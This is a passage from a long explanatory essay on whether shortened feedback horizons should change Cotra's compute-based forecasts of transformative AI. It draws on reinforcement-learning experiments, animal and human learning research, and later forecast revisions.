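The average horizon stays close to a second in both cases, so the long attempts barely change the compute estimate. Even year-long attempts require little compute compared with Cotra's long-horizon range, which assumes that every data point is about a year long.

This conclusion depends on the number of long attempts. R1-Zero's problems had clear answers, and the model could solve some of them from the start. If a project's success depends partly on luck, or if the model almost never succeeds, training may need far more than 5.3 million attempts. The compute estimate also leaves out elapsed time, and each attempt at a year-long project with real customers takes a year.

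A longer task may also need more short-horizon pretraining data before an agent can complete it even occasionally. The Minecraft agents learned to make crafting tables by imitation only when they had more than 5,000 hours of recordings. Stone tools take a skilled player about three times as many actions, and the agents made them only after pretraining on the full 70,000 hours and then doing some further imitation of people building houses. The evidence is weak, because the 70,000-hour run also used a larger network, and stone tools may be rarer in the videos.

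The long part of the Minecraft training, the trial-and-error stage, was not particularly small either. It used about 194,000 hours of play, nearly three times as many hours as the videos contain. It is small only compared with the 2.1 million hours of video that the larger network processed over 30 passes.

Another way to keep long attempts rare is to train on tasks that take a few hours and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that take a few months. A model that can divide an afternoon's work into steps might divide a year's work in the same way. But this isn't guaranteed, since the small language model that learned four-step tasks perfectly failed every sixteen-step one.

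### Does trial and error add abilities?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. The policy gradient can strengthen only behavior that the model produces. If a model solves a problem with probability p, training has to supply about log₂(1/p) bits to make success certain, but the model needs about 1/p attempts to find the solution once.

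| Chance of success before training | Bits needed | Chance of at least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 2.7 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 23% |
| One in a million | 20 | 0.03% |

The table suggests testing whether the pretrained model, given many attempts at each problem, ever finds the answers that the trained model gives on its first attempt. If it finds them within 256 attempts, training has made an existing ability more reliable. If it doesn't, training may have added a new ability.

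The test is less reliable on mathematics problems, because a model can guess the answer. On the AIME competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. An experimenter who checks only final answers will therefore credit the pretrained model with solving some problems that it can't. R1-Zero's improvement doesn't show whether the pretrained model could already solve the problems either, since R1-Zero's scores are averages over single attempts.

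The Minecraft results contain evidence for both views. Trial and error failed to teach smelting to the agent that had imitated all the videos, apparently because it almost never smelted anything by chance. This fits the view that training only sharpens what an agent can already do. But after the further imitation, trial and error produced an agent that made diamond pickaxes, which imitation alone had never come close to doing. This agent also made iron pickaxes more reliably than the people did.

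Both results make sense if trial and error can join familiar skills into a sequence that the pretrained model would almost never produce. Suppose a task needs ten skills in a row, and the model performs each with probability 0.1. It would complete the sequence about once in ten billion attempts. With a reward after every skill, however, it can master them in order, like the agent that got a bonus at every junction of the corridor. Whether training adds an ability would then depend as much on the intermediate feedback as on the pretrained model.

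Trial and error can also create skills without human examples, given enough experience. The Oxford Martin essay mentions DeepMind's programs for Atari games and Go, which passed the human level without slowing down but were very narrow. The Atari program generally got worse at one game when it trained on another, whereas pretraining on text teaches a model about thousands of subjects at once. Ord therefore expects language models to improve mainly on the tasks that developers choose for reinforcement learning, with fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining used to produce. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also predicts uneven abilities, but with faster improvement in the chosen ones than Ord expects.

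### What the recordings leave out

Human data can shorten the horizon only for skills that people have recorded. A published accounting program includes the finished code, but not the 6,000 edits behind it or the reasons for them. Someone who has run a company for ten years may know when to distrust a supplier without having written it down. Engineers can pay people to record such work, as Baker and colleagues did, but recording a ten-year project takes ten years.

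Imitation also gives no direct way to do better than the best people. Foster and colleagues' guarantee compares the learner with its expert, so even a perfect result only matches the expert's performance. Ord expects a model's progress from human text to slow near the top of the human range, where no better techniques are left to copy. A model can still exceed any one person by combining what many people know, but to find a better method than anyone has written down, it has to try things and see whether they work.

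Finally, a model that predicts human actions well may not act well itself. The programmer who phoned the client left a record only of the resulting line of code, which contains the end date of the tax year. A model trained on that line learns to write a plausible date, when it should learn to call the client. In the Minecraft experiment, the network's predictions of the paid players' actions got worse after seven passes through the videos, but its play did not. Baker and colleagues report that prediction error was often a poor guide to how well an agent would play. According to the Oxford Martin essay, frontier developers now add reinforcement learning on longer and longer tasks, which lets a model learn from the results of its own actions but brings back the wait for feedback.

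## How people learn skills whose results come late

A programmer who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has time for 800 accounting projects of a hundred hours each. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts at much shorter problems in one training run. People still become good at programming and running companies, so they must learn from more than final results. Some of the extra information comes from signals the brain produces itself, and some from teachers or earlier experience.

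### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons use to influence others. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys with the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons behaved much as the algorithm would.

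Suppose a monkey has learned that a light comes before a drop of juice worth 1. When the light comes on unexpectedly, the monkey's prediction rises from 0 to 1, so the error is +1 and the neurons fire more. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and their firing doesn't change. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −1 and they fire less. So the monkey gets a learning signal when the light comes on, before any juice arrives.

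Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning. A rat that already expects food after a tone normally learns nothing about a second cue that accompanies the tone, because the food is no surprise. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons, the rats learned about the second cue as well. Other researchers found that suppressing the neurons had the same effect as a disappointing result.

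*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different explanation, in which the animal looks back for a cause after something important happens. Suppose a mouse gets ten drops of sugar water, and a tone comes shortly before nine of them. If tones are otherwise rare, this is far more often than you would expect by chance. The mouse can then use Bayes' rule to turn the memory into a prediction. If it heard 12 tones in total, nine of them came before sugar, so the next tone has a 75 per cent chance of being followed by sugar.

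Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests on mice in which the two theories predict different dopamine responses, and the results favoured their own theory. In one test, they lengthened the delay between a tone and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds. Discounting should have reduced the tone's value, but the dopamine response to it did not change significantly, even though the mice learned the new delay. In another, one tone led to a second tone and then to sugar, and the researchers suppressed dopamine from the second tone until the sugar arrived. In temporal-difference learning, value reaches the first tone through the second, so the mice should have failed to learn, but all of them learned.

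The researchers can't rule out that temporal-difference learning could fit their results if mice divide time into states in an unusual way. They also measured dopamine in only one region, the nucleus accumbens core. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* argues for prediction errors, noting that in some tasks a small dopamine signal does move back from the reward towards the cue, as temporal-difference learning requires.

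Qian and colleagues also defended forward prediction. They gave mice extra rewards and found that the response to the original cue weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when another cue preceded them. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that looking back could produce the same result if mice treat the two cues as similar. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* reports that in this kind of experiment, the mice's licking follows their dopamine more closely than it follows the predicted value, so licking may be a poor measure of what a mouse expects. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either improve the temporal-difference account considerably or abandon it.

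The two theories differ less in what they imply for the feedback horizon than the dispute suggests. An animal that looks back learns nothing about the tone until the sugar arrives. But once it has learned that the tone leads to sugar, it also looks for what causes the tone, so later learning no longer has to wait for the sugar. However, the delays in Jeong and colleagues' experiments lasted only seconds, and neither theory explains how a person learns from the failure of a project that began a year ago.

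*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If 60 rewards at one-minute intervals teach a mouse that a tone predicts a reward, three rewards at 20-minute intervals should teach a second mouse the same thing in the same hour. The second mouse would be 20 times as data-efficient if data is counted in rewards, but no more efficient if it is counted in hours. The finding concerns the time between rewards, not the delay between a cue and its reward, so it doesn't show that mice learn equally well when results come late.

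### Subgoals without a reward

People can also judge their progress against a subgoal. *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway et al., 2011) looked for the prediction errors this would produce. Participants steered a truck on a screen, first to a package and then to a house. On some trials, the package jumped further from the truck but nearer to the house, so the whole route stayed the same length. The jump should cause a negative prediction error (a signal that things are going worse than expected) only in a learner that treats the package as a subgoal, because the delivery is no further away.

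Scalp recordings from nine people showed a response like the one that follows bad news about a reward. In a brain scanner, 30 others showed more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex the further the jump left the package from the truck. The researchers also checked that reaching the package wasn't a reward in itself. When 22 people chose between two packages, they strongly preferred the shorter total route, and the distance to the package made no significant difference.

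*Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, a follow-up by Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues, complicates this result. This time the jump instead brought the subgoal closer, from 395 pixels away to 120, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose again. A region that responds in the same way to changes for the better and for the worse may only register that the situation has changed, but a learner needs to know whether it has improved. When information about the subgoal arrived together with information about the final reward, the region's activity reflected only the information about the final reward.

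The 2011 experiments also found a response to good news in the nucleus accumbens in a group of 14 people. The follow-up tested 30 people and found no such response, as Mas-Herrero et al. (2019) also point out. They add that subgoals speed up learning mainly when the learner already knows them and they suit the task. The truck drivers knew their subgoals from the start, so the experiments show at most that the brain tracks subgoals, not that tracking them taught anyone a skill.

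### Replaying the past

The brain can also replay an experience after it ends. In Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019), *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, people learned sequences of objects and then rested. Their brain activity replayed the sequences faster than they had experienced them, and the replay reversed direction after a reward. Reverse replay might help a person connect a result to earlier choices, as it does for a program that stores its attempts and replays them backward.

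Liu, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *Experience replay is associated with efficient non-local learning*, tested whether such replay helps people assign credit. Participants learned six sequences, each of which led from one of three starting items to one of two endings. They then found out which ending earned a reward by trying only two of the sequences. Afterwards, they also preferred the rewarded ending in the other four sequences, which they had not tried again. People who learned this efficiently tended to replay these four sequences backward, at about 160 milliseconds per item. At that speed, replaying all 6,000 edits of the accounting project would take about 16 minutes, although the sequences in the experiment were very short.

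That link is a correlation, and *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* reproduces the change in preferences with a model of memory that doesn't pass values backwards. Experiments on rats provide some additional evidence. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (Roscow, Howe and colleagues, 2025) compared four models of how rats learned a maze over several days. A model that mostly replays surprising results fit best, ahead of models with random replay or none. *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* (Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki, 2020) reports that rats sometimes replayed an efficient route they had never taken, and that the brain activity during learning was necessary for the new behaviour to become stable.

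### What practice with a teacher explains

A violin student may wait years for an important audition, but a teacher can correct a bow stroke within seconds. In 1993 Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer argued that deliberate practice explains most of the differences between performers. They used the term for exercises designed to improve particular weaknesses, with feedback on each try. The violin students in their study estimated that they had practised more at each higher level of skill.

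Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested the claim in a 2014 meta-analysis of 88 studies. Practice explained 26 per cent of the variance in performance in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sports, 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in professions. Ericsson's side objected in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that the meta-analysis included any activity "interpretable" as deliberate practice instead of using the definition proposed in 1993.

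Estimates depend on which studies are included, but even the more favourable analyses leave much of the variance in performance unexplained. *Facing facts about deliberate practice* (Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues, 2014) estimates that practice explains about a third of the variance in both music and chess, after correcting for unreliable measurements. *The influence of deliberate practice on musical achievement* (Platz, Kopiez and colleagues, 2014) combines 13 studies, with 788 people in total, and finds a correlation of 0.61, which corresponds to 37 per cent of the variance. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeats the violin study with interviewers who didn't know how good each student was, and does not replicate its core finding. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* reviews five meta-analyses and concludes that practice is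 important but usually explains less than half of the variance.

None of these percentages measures how much time early feedback saves. If every student at a conservatoire has a teacher who corrects mistakes immediately, the corrections can't explain why some students play better than others, even if nobody could learn the violin without being corrected. To measure the time saved, researchers would have to give similar students the same corrections after different delays.

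Some evidence from music suggests that hours alone are not enough. *Music performance anxiety* describes a finding that practice time predicts achievement only through formal practice, which includes working towards goals and monitoring one's own playing. Among people with equal amounts of formal practice, those who spent more time playing tended to achieve less. This may be because informal playing teaches little, or because students who struggle play for longer.

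### When nobody supplies an earlier signal

In 1989 John Sterman published an experiment on delayed effects, known in business schools as the beer game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next in the chain, and deliveries take about four weeks of game time. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week for the rest of the game. This single change caused large shortages followed by large surpluses, and the average team's costs were about ten times those of a good ordering rule.

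The players tended to forget the beer they had already ordered. A wholesaler who is eight cases short might order eight extra cases every week until the first extra cases arrive. After four weeks, 32 extra cases are on order to cover a shortage of eight. Many players then blamed the customers for swings that the players' own orders had caused.

Each player has to cope with the mistakes of three others as well as the delay. Most participants played only once, so the experiment shows how badly people handle delayed effects at first, but not how long they would need to learn.

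Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Gary Klein had studied skilled firefighters, but in 2009 they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well, while picking individual shares does not. People can feel sure of a judgement in either case, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted.

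A programmer could develop good intuition about which edits will break a test, since the test results come within minutes. The same programmer might work for decades without learning which designs are still easy to maintain after ten years, because few people stay with a project long enough to find out. People therefore seem to need earlier signals for much the same reason programs do.

### New games in a few minutes

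If people have no general solution to late feedback, they need another advantage to learn from so few attempts. Video games allow a direct comparison with programs. In the Atari game Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) reports that beginners play better than chance within a few minutes, and sooner if they first watch an expert. One of its authors scored 4,060 points after about five minutes and 6,710 within 20. People can also work out that they should build the igloo without seeing their score rise, so they supply some of their own intermediate goals.

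DQN trained for about 925 hours on each game. A later agent, from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), needed 390 million frames per game, or about 1,800 hours at 60 frames a second, to beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. It reached that level last in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may play very many episodes before it gets any useful experience. But EfficientZero (2021) had already beaten a human tester in 14 of 26 games after two hours of play, so the gap between agents and people depends heavily on the game and the method.

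Much of the human advantage comes from knowledge people already have. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, changed the graphics of a simple game so that familiar clues no longer helped. Players normally see at once that a ladder is for climbing, and they can tell objects from the background. With some of these clues hidden, the time people needed to finish the game rose from 2 minutes to over 20. The rules and rewards stayed the same, so the timing of feedback did not change. The players still knew what a game is and could reason about what to try next.

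*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) takes the opposite approach by giving a program some of this knowledge. The program, EMPA, starts with the assumption that a game contains objects, agents and goals that obey some kind of physics. It generates possible rules, acts to test them, and plans with the rules it has found. The researchers compared it with people on games that require long-range planning as well as quick reactions. But they supplied EMPA's starting assumptions, so it can't show how a learner might acquire them.

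Hilton and colleagues made two rough comparisons between people and their agents. Both use the learning curve they would expect from an infinitely large network, which would be more efficient than any network they trained.

| Game | Person | Extrapolated model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | a few episodes | 18 million interactions | about 10,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 50 to 500 hours | 5 billion interactions | 100 to 1,000 |

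The gap is larger in StarPilot, a shooting game that gives a point for every enemy destroyed, than in Dota 2, where feedback comes later. This suggests that late feedback is not the main reason for the gap. Hilton and colleagues consider the StarPilot comparison unfair, though, because the network has to learn to see, while a person already can. The Dota 2 program doesn't have to learn this, because it gets a structured description of the game. The researchers expect a smaller gap for models that have learned useful representations before they start to play.

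### The experience that comes before the first attempt

The Dota 2 ratio counts only the hours a person spends on the game. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience. The model's 5 billion interactions come to about 50,000 hours, so if all the person's waking hours count, the person has had more than twice as much experience as the model. This isn't a fair comparison either, because the person also learned to talk, read and cook in that time, while the model learned only Dota 2.

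Some of that experience contains results that other people waited years to see. A medical student can learn in one lecture that a drug causes harm after ten years, because earlier doctors followed their patients for that long. Natural selection also shaped the student's brain, including whatever signals it produces when a plan starts to go wrong.

The human evidence therefore supports the claim that a learner with this preparation can learn to do many long tasks from early feedback and a few final results. The evidence doesn't show that early feedback alone could produce such a learner, or how much compute that would take. Cotra's argument from evolution is about the compute needed to build the learner, so examples of people who learn quickly don't refute it. A pretrained language model gets part of the preparation from human text, and the compute it still needs depends on how much of the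 rest the text leaves out.

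## Should compute forecasts assume a shortened horizon?

Cotra's 2020 forecast already assumes some shortening. She begins with an argument that a transformative model must train with feedback over months or years. She then gives the most weight to horizons between 17 minutes and 12 days, because engineers might find ways to shorten this delay by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A forecaster who starts from that range and applies this reduction again would count it twice.

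### Why a learner might need months of feedback

Cotra calls a model transformative if it raises the rate of economic growth about tenfold. It could do this by replacing people in a wide range of jobs or by speeding up research. Either way, it would keep facing tasks that its training did not cover, so it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does.

By 2020, GPT-3 had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Cotra attributed this to stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, which applies the same simple rule to every example. Decades of use had not made the procedure much more efficient, and she doubted that researchers would write a far better one by hand. She thought they were more likely to train a model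 on many unfamiliar skills until it developed its own way of learning, an approach called meta-learning.

One data point in meta-learning is a whole attempt to learn something, which nobody can score until the model has had time to learn. Cotra first guesses, by analogy with evolution, that H is the length of a generation, which was months or years. In the training run she imagines, copies of a model compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, and each episode lasts several subjective years. The model would have to run much faster than a person thinks, or training would take too long.

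However, the length of a generation is weak evidence for H. Natural selection works only through survival and offspring, while an engineer can compare two models by giving each an unfamiliar video game for an hour. But the model that learns better in an hour might not learn better over six months if learning over months takes abilities that an hour-long test doesn't measure, such as deciding what to practise next.

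### Where a shorter horizon could come from

Cotra's reasons for expecting a shorter horizon include most of the techniques in the earlier sections. She adds that training can rely on little human feedback only if judging the work is simpler than doing it. In that case, a small judge model can learn from a little human feedback and then score a much larger model many times.

Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. A model trained to add numbers of one, two and three digits might learn the general rule and then add numbers of any length. People plan for outcomes more than a generation away, although natural selection could rarely act on such plans directly.

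The long part of a task may also be easy to learn. In Cotra's example, an agent has to control a complicated body, and it earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Moving at all is hard to learn but gives quick feedback, while "keep going left" takes 10,000 steps to test but is a very simple rule. If the agent needs N data points of one step and M data points of 10,000 steps, the average horizon is

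(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

If short data points take one step and long ones take 10,000, a mix of a million short and ten long data points averages 1.1 steps per data point. With a thousand long ones, the average rises to 11. Cotra cites OpenAI Five as a real example, but its final discount horizon of 14 minutes makes it a weaker one than she thought.

Another of her reasons is that an agent may need to act only at the start of an episode, and uses no compute while the consequences play out. Suppose a model spends two days deciding whether to invest in a new company, and the company succeeds or fails seven years later. The model computed for only two days, so the data point adds two days to H, not seven years. A forecast based on FLOP could therefore be right about the compute needed for training and still give a date that is much too early, because the results take years to arrive.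 Records of old investments would avoid the wait, but they show only what happened to decisions that people made.

Cotra expects that fully exploiting these possibilities will take infrastructure and know-how, so a horizon of a few subjective minutes is more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than it was in 2020. Her model keeps the probability of each horizon length fixed, though she writes that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time.

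### How a few long tasks raise the average

If training mixes short and long tasks, H is an average over them, and a small share of long tasks can account for most of it. Cotra describes three views of the mixture.

On one view, almost all training compute goes to predicting what comes next, because the concepts the model learns this way transfer to other skills with very little further training. H would then stay near a second.

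Another view is that some of the data must consist of long tasks, particularly learning a complex skill over months or years. If 1 per cent of data points last a year, H is at least 0.01 × 365 days, or about 3.7 days. If 10 per cent do, H is at least five weeks. To keep H below an hour, no more than about one data point in 8,800 could last a year. The 5.3 million long attempts that an earlier section added to Cotra's central model are only one data point in 120 million, far below that limit, so H could stay under an hour if so few are enough.

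The remaining view is that each skill partly transfers to the next longer one. Suppose horizons run from 1 second to a billion seconds (32 years) in tenfold steps. A share q of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on, with whatever remains going to the longest. The average is then

H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 100(1 − q)² + … + 10⁸(1 − q)⁸] + 10⁹(1 − q)⁹ seconds

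| Share q at each step | H |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds |

Cotra gives the values for 0.2 and 0.8, and the others follow from the same formula. With q = 0.8, only one data point in two million lasts 32 years, yet these account for more than half of the total experience. Changing q from 0.8 to 0.9 divides H by a hundred.

None of the experiments in the earlier sections measured q. They show that early feedback and practice on short tasks can help, but a forecaster would need to know how much long practice is still needed once short practice stops helping. Cotra leaned towards the second view when she began her report and was very uncertain by the end. She found that different intuitions on this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked with.

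### The weights and how they changed

Cotra's own text gives the short range a probability of 20 per cent, the medium range 30 per cent and the long range 15 per cent. Hobbhahn (2022) lists the same figures beside his own in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, but the guide from Epoch AI reports 15 per cent for short horizons and 20 per cent for long ones.

The other estimates in the table start from different biological quantities. The lifetime estimate uses the computation in one human brain from birth to adulthood. The genome estimate assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution estimate uses all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Each column includes a 10 per cent probability that none of the estimates is high enough.

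| Estimate | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Median year | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 |

Hobbhahn's best guess is 16 years earlier than Cotra's, but almost none of the difference comes from their assumptions about horizons. He assigns probabilities of 32, 46 and 22 per cent to the three horizon ranges, and she assigns 31, 46 and 23. His date is earlier mainly because he assumes a model that runs on about a thirtieth of the computation she assumed, and because he expects algorithms to improve faster. Only his aggressive version moves much probability to short horizons, and by December 2023 he thought even that version was too slow.

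Cotra's own change of mind had more to do with horizons. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives a 15 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, while her 2020 report gave about 15 per cent by 2036. One reason for the change was that she now required less of a model for it to count as transformative. She thought that automating most of AI research could be enough, since the faster research would soon produce models that could automate other sciences.

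She thought AI research was unusually well suited to short-horizon training. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, and a program shows much of the reasoning behind it, while a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and the failed experiments. She therefore put significant weight on a training run that used about as much compute as training a language model of roughly the brain's size, with H near one second. Such a run could still include trial and error, as long as that stage needed far less data than predicting text.

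In her update, she wrote that the first transformative models may not need the ability to learn over months, which takes long to train. She did not claim that engineers had found a way to train that ability with early feedback, and in the two years since her report she had seen little evidence that training it now took little compute. She did not count EfficientZero's two hours of Atari play as an example, because she thought those hours mostly taught the program how each game works, which a person grasps in a minute or less.

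### Objections to the concept itself

Hobbhahn did not change horizon length because he wasn't sure it captures what matters, though he had nothing better to replace it with. Other critics go further and argue that horizon length isn't a real feature of deep learning, because if it were, researchers would have had to include it in their scaling laws. They say long waits for feedback are a problem only for learners that depend on rare rewards, and that both brains and advanced networks learn mostly by predicting what they will sense next.

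This claim is largely right about pretraining, where every token provides feedback, but it is too strong for deep learning as a whole. Hilton and colleagues found that, in a controlled task, a longer horizon increased the data needed beyond a fixed amount required at any horizon. Researchers who measure only how well models predict text have no reason to look for such an effect.

The critics' better argument is that developers don't have to use meta-learning. They will choose it only if it is the cheapest way to get the ability they want, so the cost of a long-horizon run is an upper limit on the cost of that ability. The argument fails only if no cheaper method produces the same ability. A defender of long horizons would say that no cheaper method produces the ability to learn an unfamiliar field over several months, and no experiment has yet settled the question.

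### What happened to compute and task lengths

Cotra's medians assume 2020 algorithms, so a comparison with later training runs has to correct for algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP in 2020. Since then, the compute in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms have made each FLOP about three times as effective every year. Effective compute has therefore grown 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms improving by only about 30 per cent a year.

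Extrapolating these growth rates over six years gives a largest run of about 2e26 FLOP in 2026, equivalent to about 1.5e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The trend passes one rough check, since it predicts 1.3e24 FLOP for 2022 and Epoch AI's guide from that year gives about 2.5e24 FLOP for Google's PaLM.

| Range | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Shortfall in 2026 | Years to close it at 10.7-fold growth | Years at 3.6-fold growth |
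|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1e31 | 70 times | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 3e34 | 200,000 times | 5 | 10 |
| Long | 1e38 | 700 million times | 9 | 16 |

By this estimate, training runs haven't reached even the short-horizon median, so events up to 2026 can't show which range is right. Transformative AI arriving within the next two or three years would be evidence for the short range. The long range would become more likely if compute passed the medians of the other two ranges without producing transformative AI.

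The table also helps explain why Astral Codex Ten concludes that the choice of horizon hardly matters. The medium range sits in the middle of Cotra's estimates, so using it alone barely changes the average forecast. And when effective compute grows tenfold a year, even a millionfold difference in H takes only about six years to overcome. But choosing between the short and long ranges still changes the forecast by seven years at the recent rate of growth, or 13 years at the rate Cotra expected.

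Task lengths seem to offer a more direct test. Astral Codex Ten reports that by February 2026 AI systems had moved past tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and had almost reached those that take a day. In May 2026 METR's chart listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Astral Codex Ten infers that the "seconds" estimate is ruled out, and that an estimate of years is unlikely because most projects take less than a year or can be split up.

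The inference treats the length of tasks that a finished model completes as if it were H. But a model could train on data points of seconds or minutes and then work for a day by dividing the work into familiar steps. Recent models' success on long tasks is therefore compatible with the short range.

It doesn't establish the short range either. Developers now include longer and longer tasks in the trial-and-error stage, as Ord notes, and those tasks may be why the models succeed. Suppose a model completes the hundred-hour accounting project after a training run in which one data point in a million was a hundred-hour project and the rest took a second each. The average horizon was only about 1.4 seconds, but the model might have failed without those few projects. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a model with equal compute, exclude tasks longer than an hour from one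 copy's training, and test both on week-long tasks.

### Which savings belong in a forecast

A forecast should subtract only what a technique saves in total computation. A lower discount factor, a bootstrapped value function or an automatic test adds little computation to each attempt, so when it reduces the number of attempts, it reduces compute by almost the same proportion. A learned judge adds more. Suppose a run takes 100 units of compute with feedback only on outcomes, and step-by-step rewards cut the number of attempts to a fifth, roughly as in Setlur and colleagues' experiments. The attempts then take 20 units, but if building and running the judge takes another 30, the total falls only to 50. Forecasts should make the same correction for world models, because some of them reduce the experience needed by using more compute.

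The savings from different techniques also don't generally multiply, because several techniques may remove the same delay. In the made-up rule from the section on discounting, a task with horizon h needs 100 + h data. Shortening h from 10,000 to 100 cuts the data from 10,100 to 200, a saving of about 50 times. If two techniques could each do this alone, multiplying their savings would give more than 2,500 times. But no combination can save more than about 100 times, because the fixed 100 remains even when h is 1.

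When techniques remove different obstacles, their combined effect can be larger than the product of their separate effects. In Baker and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, agents made diamond pickaxes only when trained with both imitation and intermediate rewards. A forecaster therefore needs to compare results for the whole combination of techniques with those for a realistic alternative.

Whether estimates of algorithmic progress already include these savings depends on how researchers measured that progress. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 2020 measurements of image classifiers. In those measurements, the best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than the best network of 2012 to reach the same accuracy. Every training image comes with a label, so none of that gain can have come from earlier feedback. A forecast could therefore add a separate saving for shorter horizons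 to this figure without double counting.

Trends measured on agent tasks already include savings from better step feedback. Suppose the compute needed to train an agent for a certain office task falls tenfold in two years, and better step feedback accounts for a factor of five within that. A forecaster who applies the tenfold trend and then divides by another five for step feedback counts the same saving twice. The threefold annual improvement in the 2026 review is harder to classify. If it reflects how well models predict text, it leaves out most of the savings on long tasks, but if it reflects scores on those tasks, it includes them.

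Cotra's own model has a related problem. According to Epoch AI, she caps future algorithmic progress at a level that varies between biological estimates. If the progress she allows for a long-horizon estimate already includes ways to shorten the horizon, then shifting probability toward short horizons over time, as she recommends, would count some of that progress twice.

### Tasks without early signals

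The savings also vary between tasks. Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats software engineering ("SWE") tasks as a separate class when their results are easy and cheap to check. It predicts that, by the end of 2026, AI systems will complete half of the tasks in this class that would take a person years or decades, provided that the tasks need few new ideas. It predicts a 90 per cent success rate only for tasks that would take a person hours or days.

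If the examiner can turn the accounting project's requirements into tests, the project belongs to this class, and a forecast can reasonably assume an H of minutes or hours for it. The length of the task then mainly affects how many steps the model must get right in a row.

There is much less to check along the way in a new research programme or a company's strategy. An overseer can judge whether each memo is well argued, but not whether customers will still want the product in five years. Engineers also have the most trouble producing many attempts at these tasks, which may hold back progress more than a lack of FLOP does.

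Whether a shortened horizon changes the forecast date depends on which tasks AI must automate first. If automating AI research is enough, and researchers can judge most of that work within hours or days, then Cotra's short and medium ranges apply. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by the AI Futures team that AI systems need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before they can seriously speed up their own development. The article argues that longer projects can be split up, since employees often leave within a year and the work continues. But their successors rely on managers, documents and habits that took longer to develop, so a series of short jobs may need a long-term memory that no individual worker has.

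### Forecasts that leave H out

Later models mostly don't estimate H. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Tom Davidson, 2023) describes a model that uses total training requirements instead. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. Tasks with late feedback may account for part of that factor, but the model doesn't separate them from tasks that are hard for other reasons.

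The model also lets AI speed up research before it can do everything, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox replaced the model's inputs with Epoch AI's newer figures, without changing any assumption about horizons, and the date became 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten.

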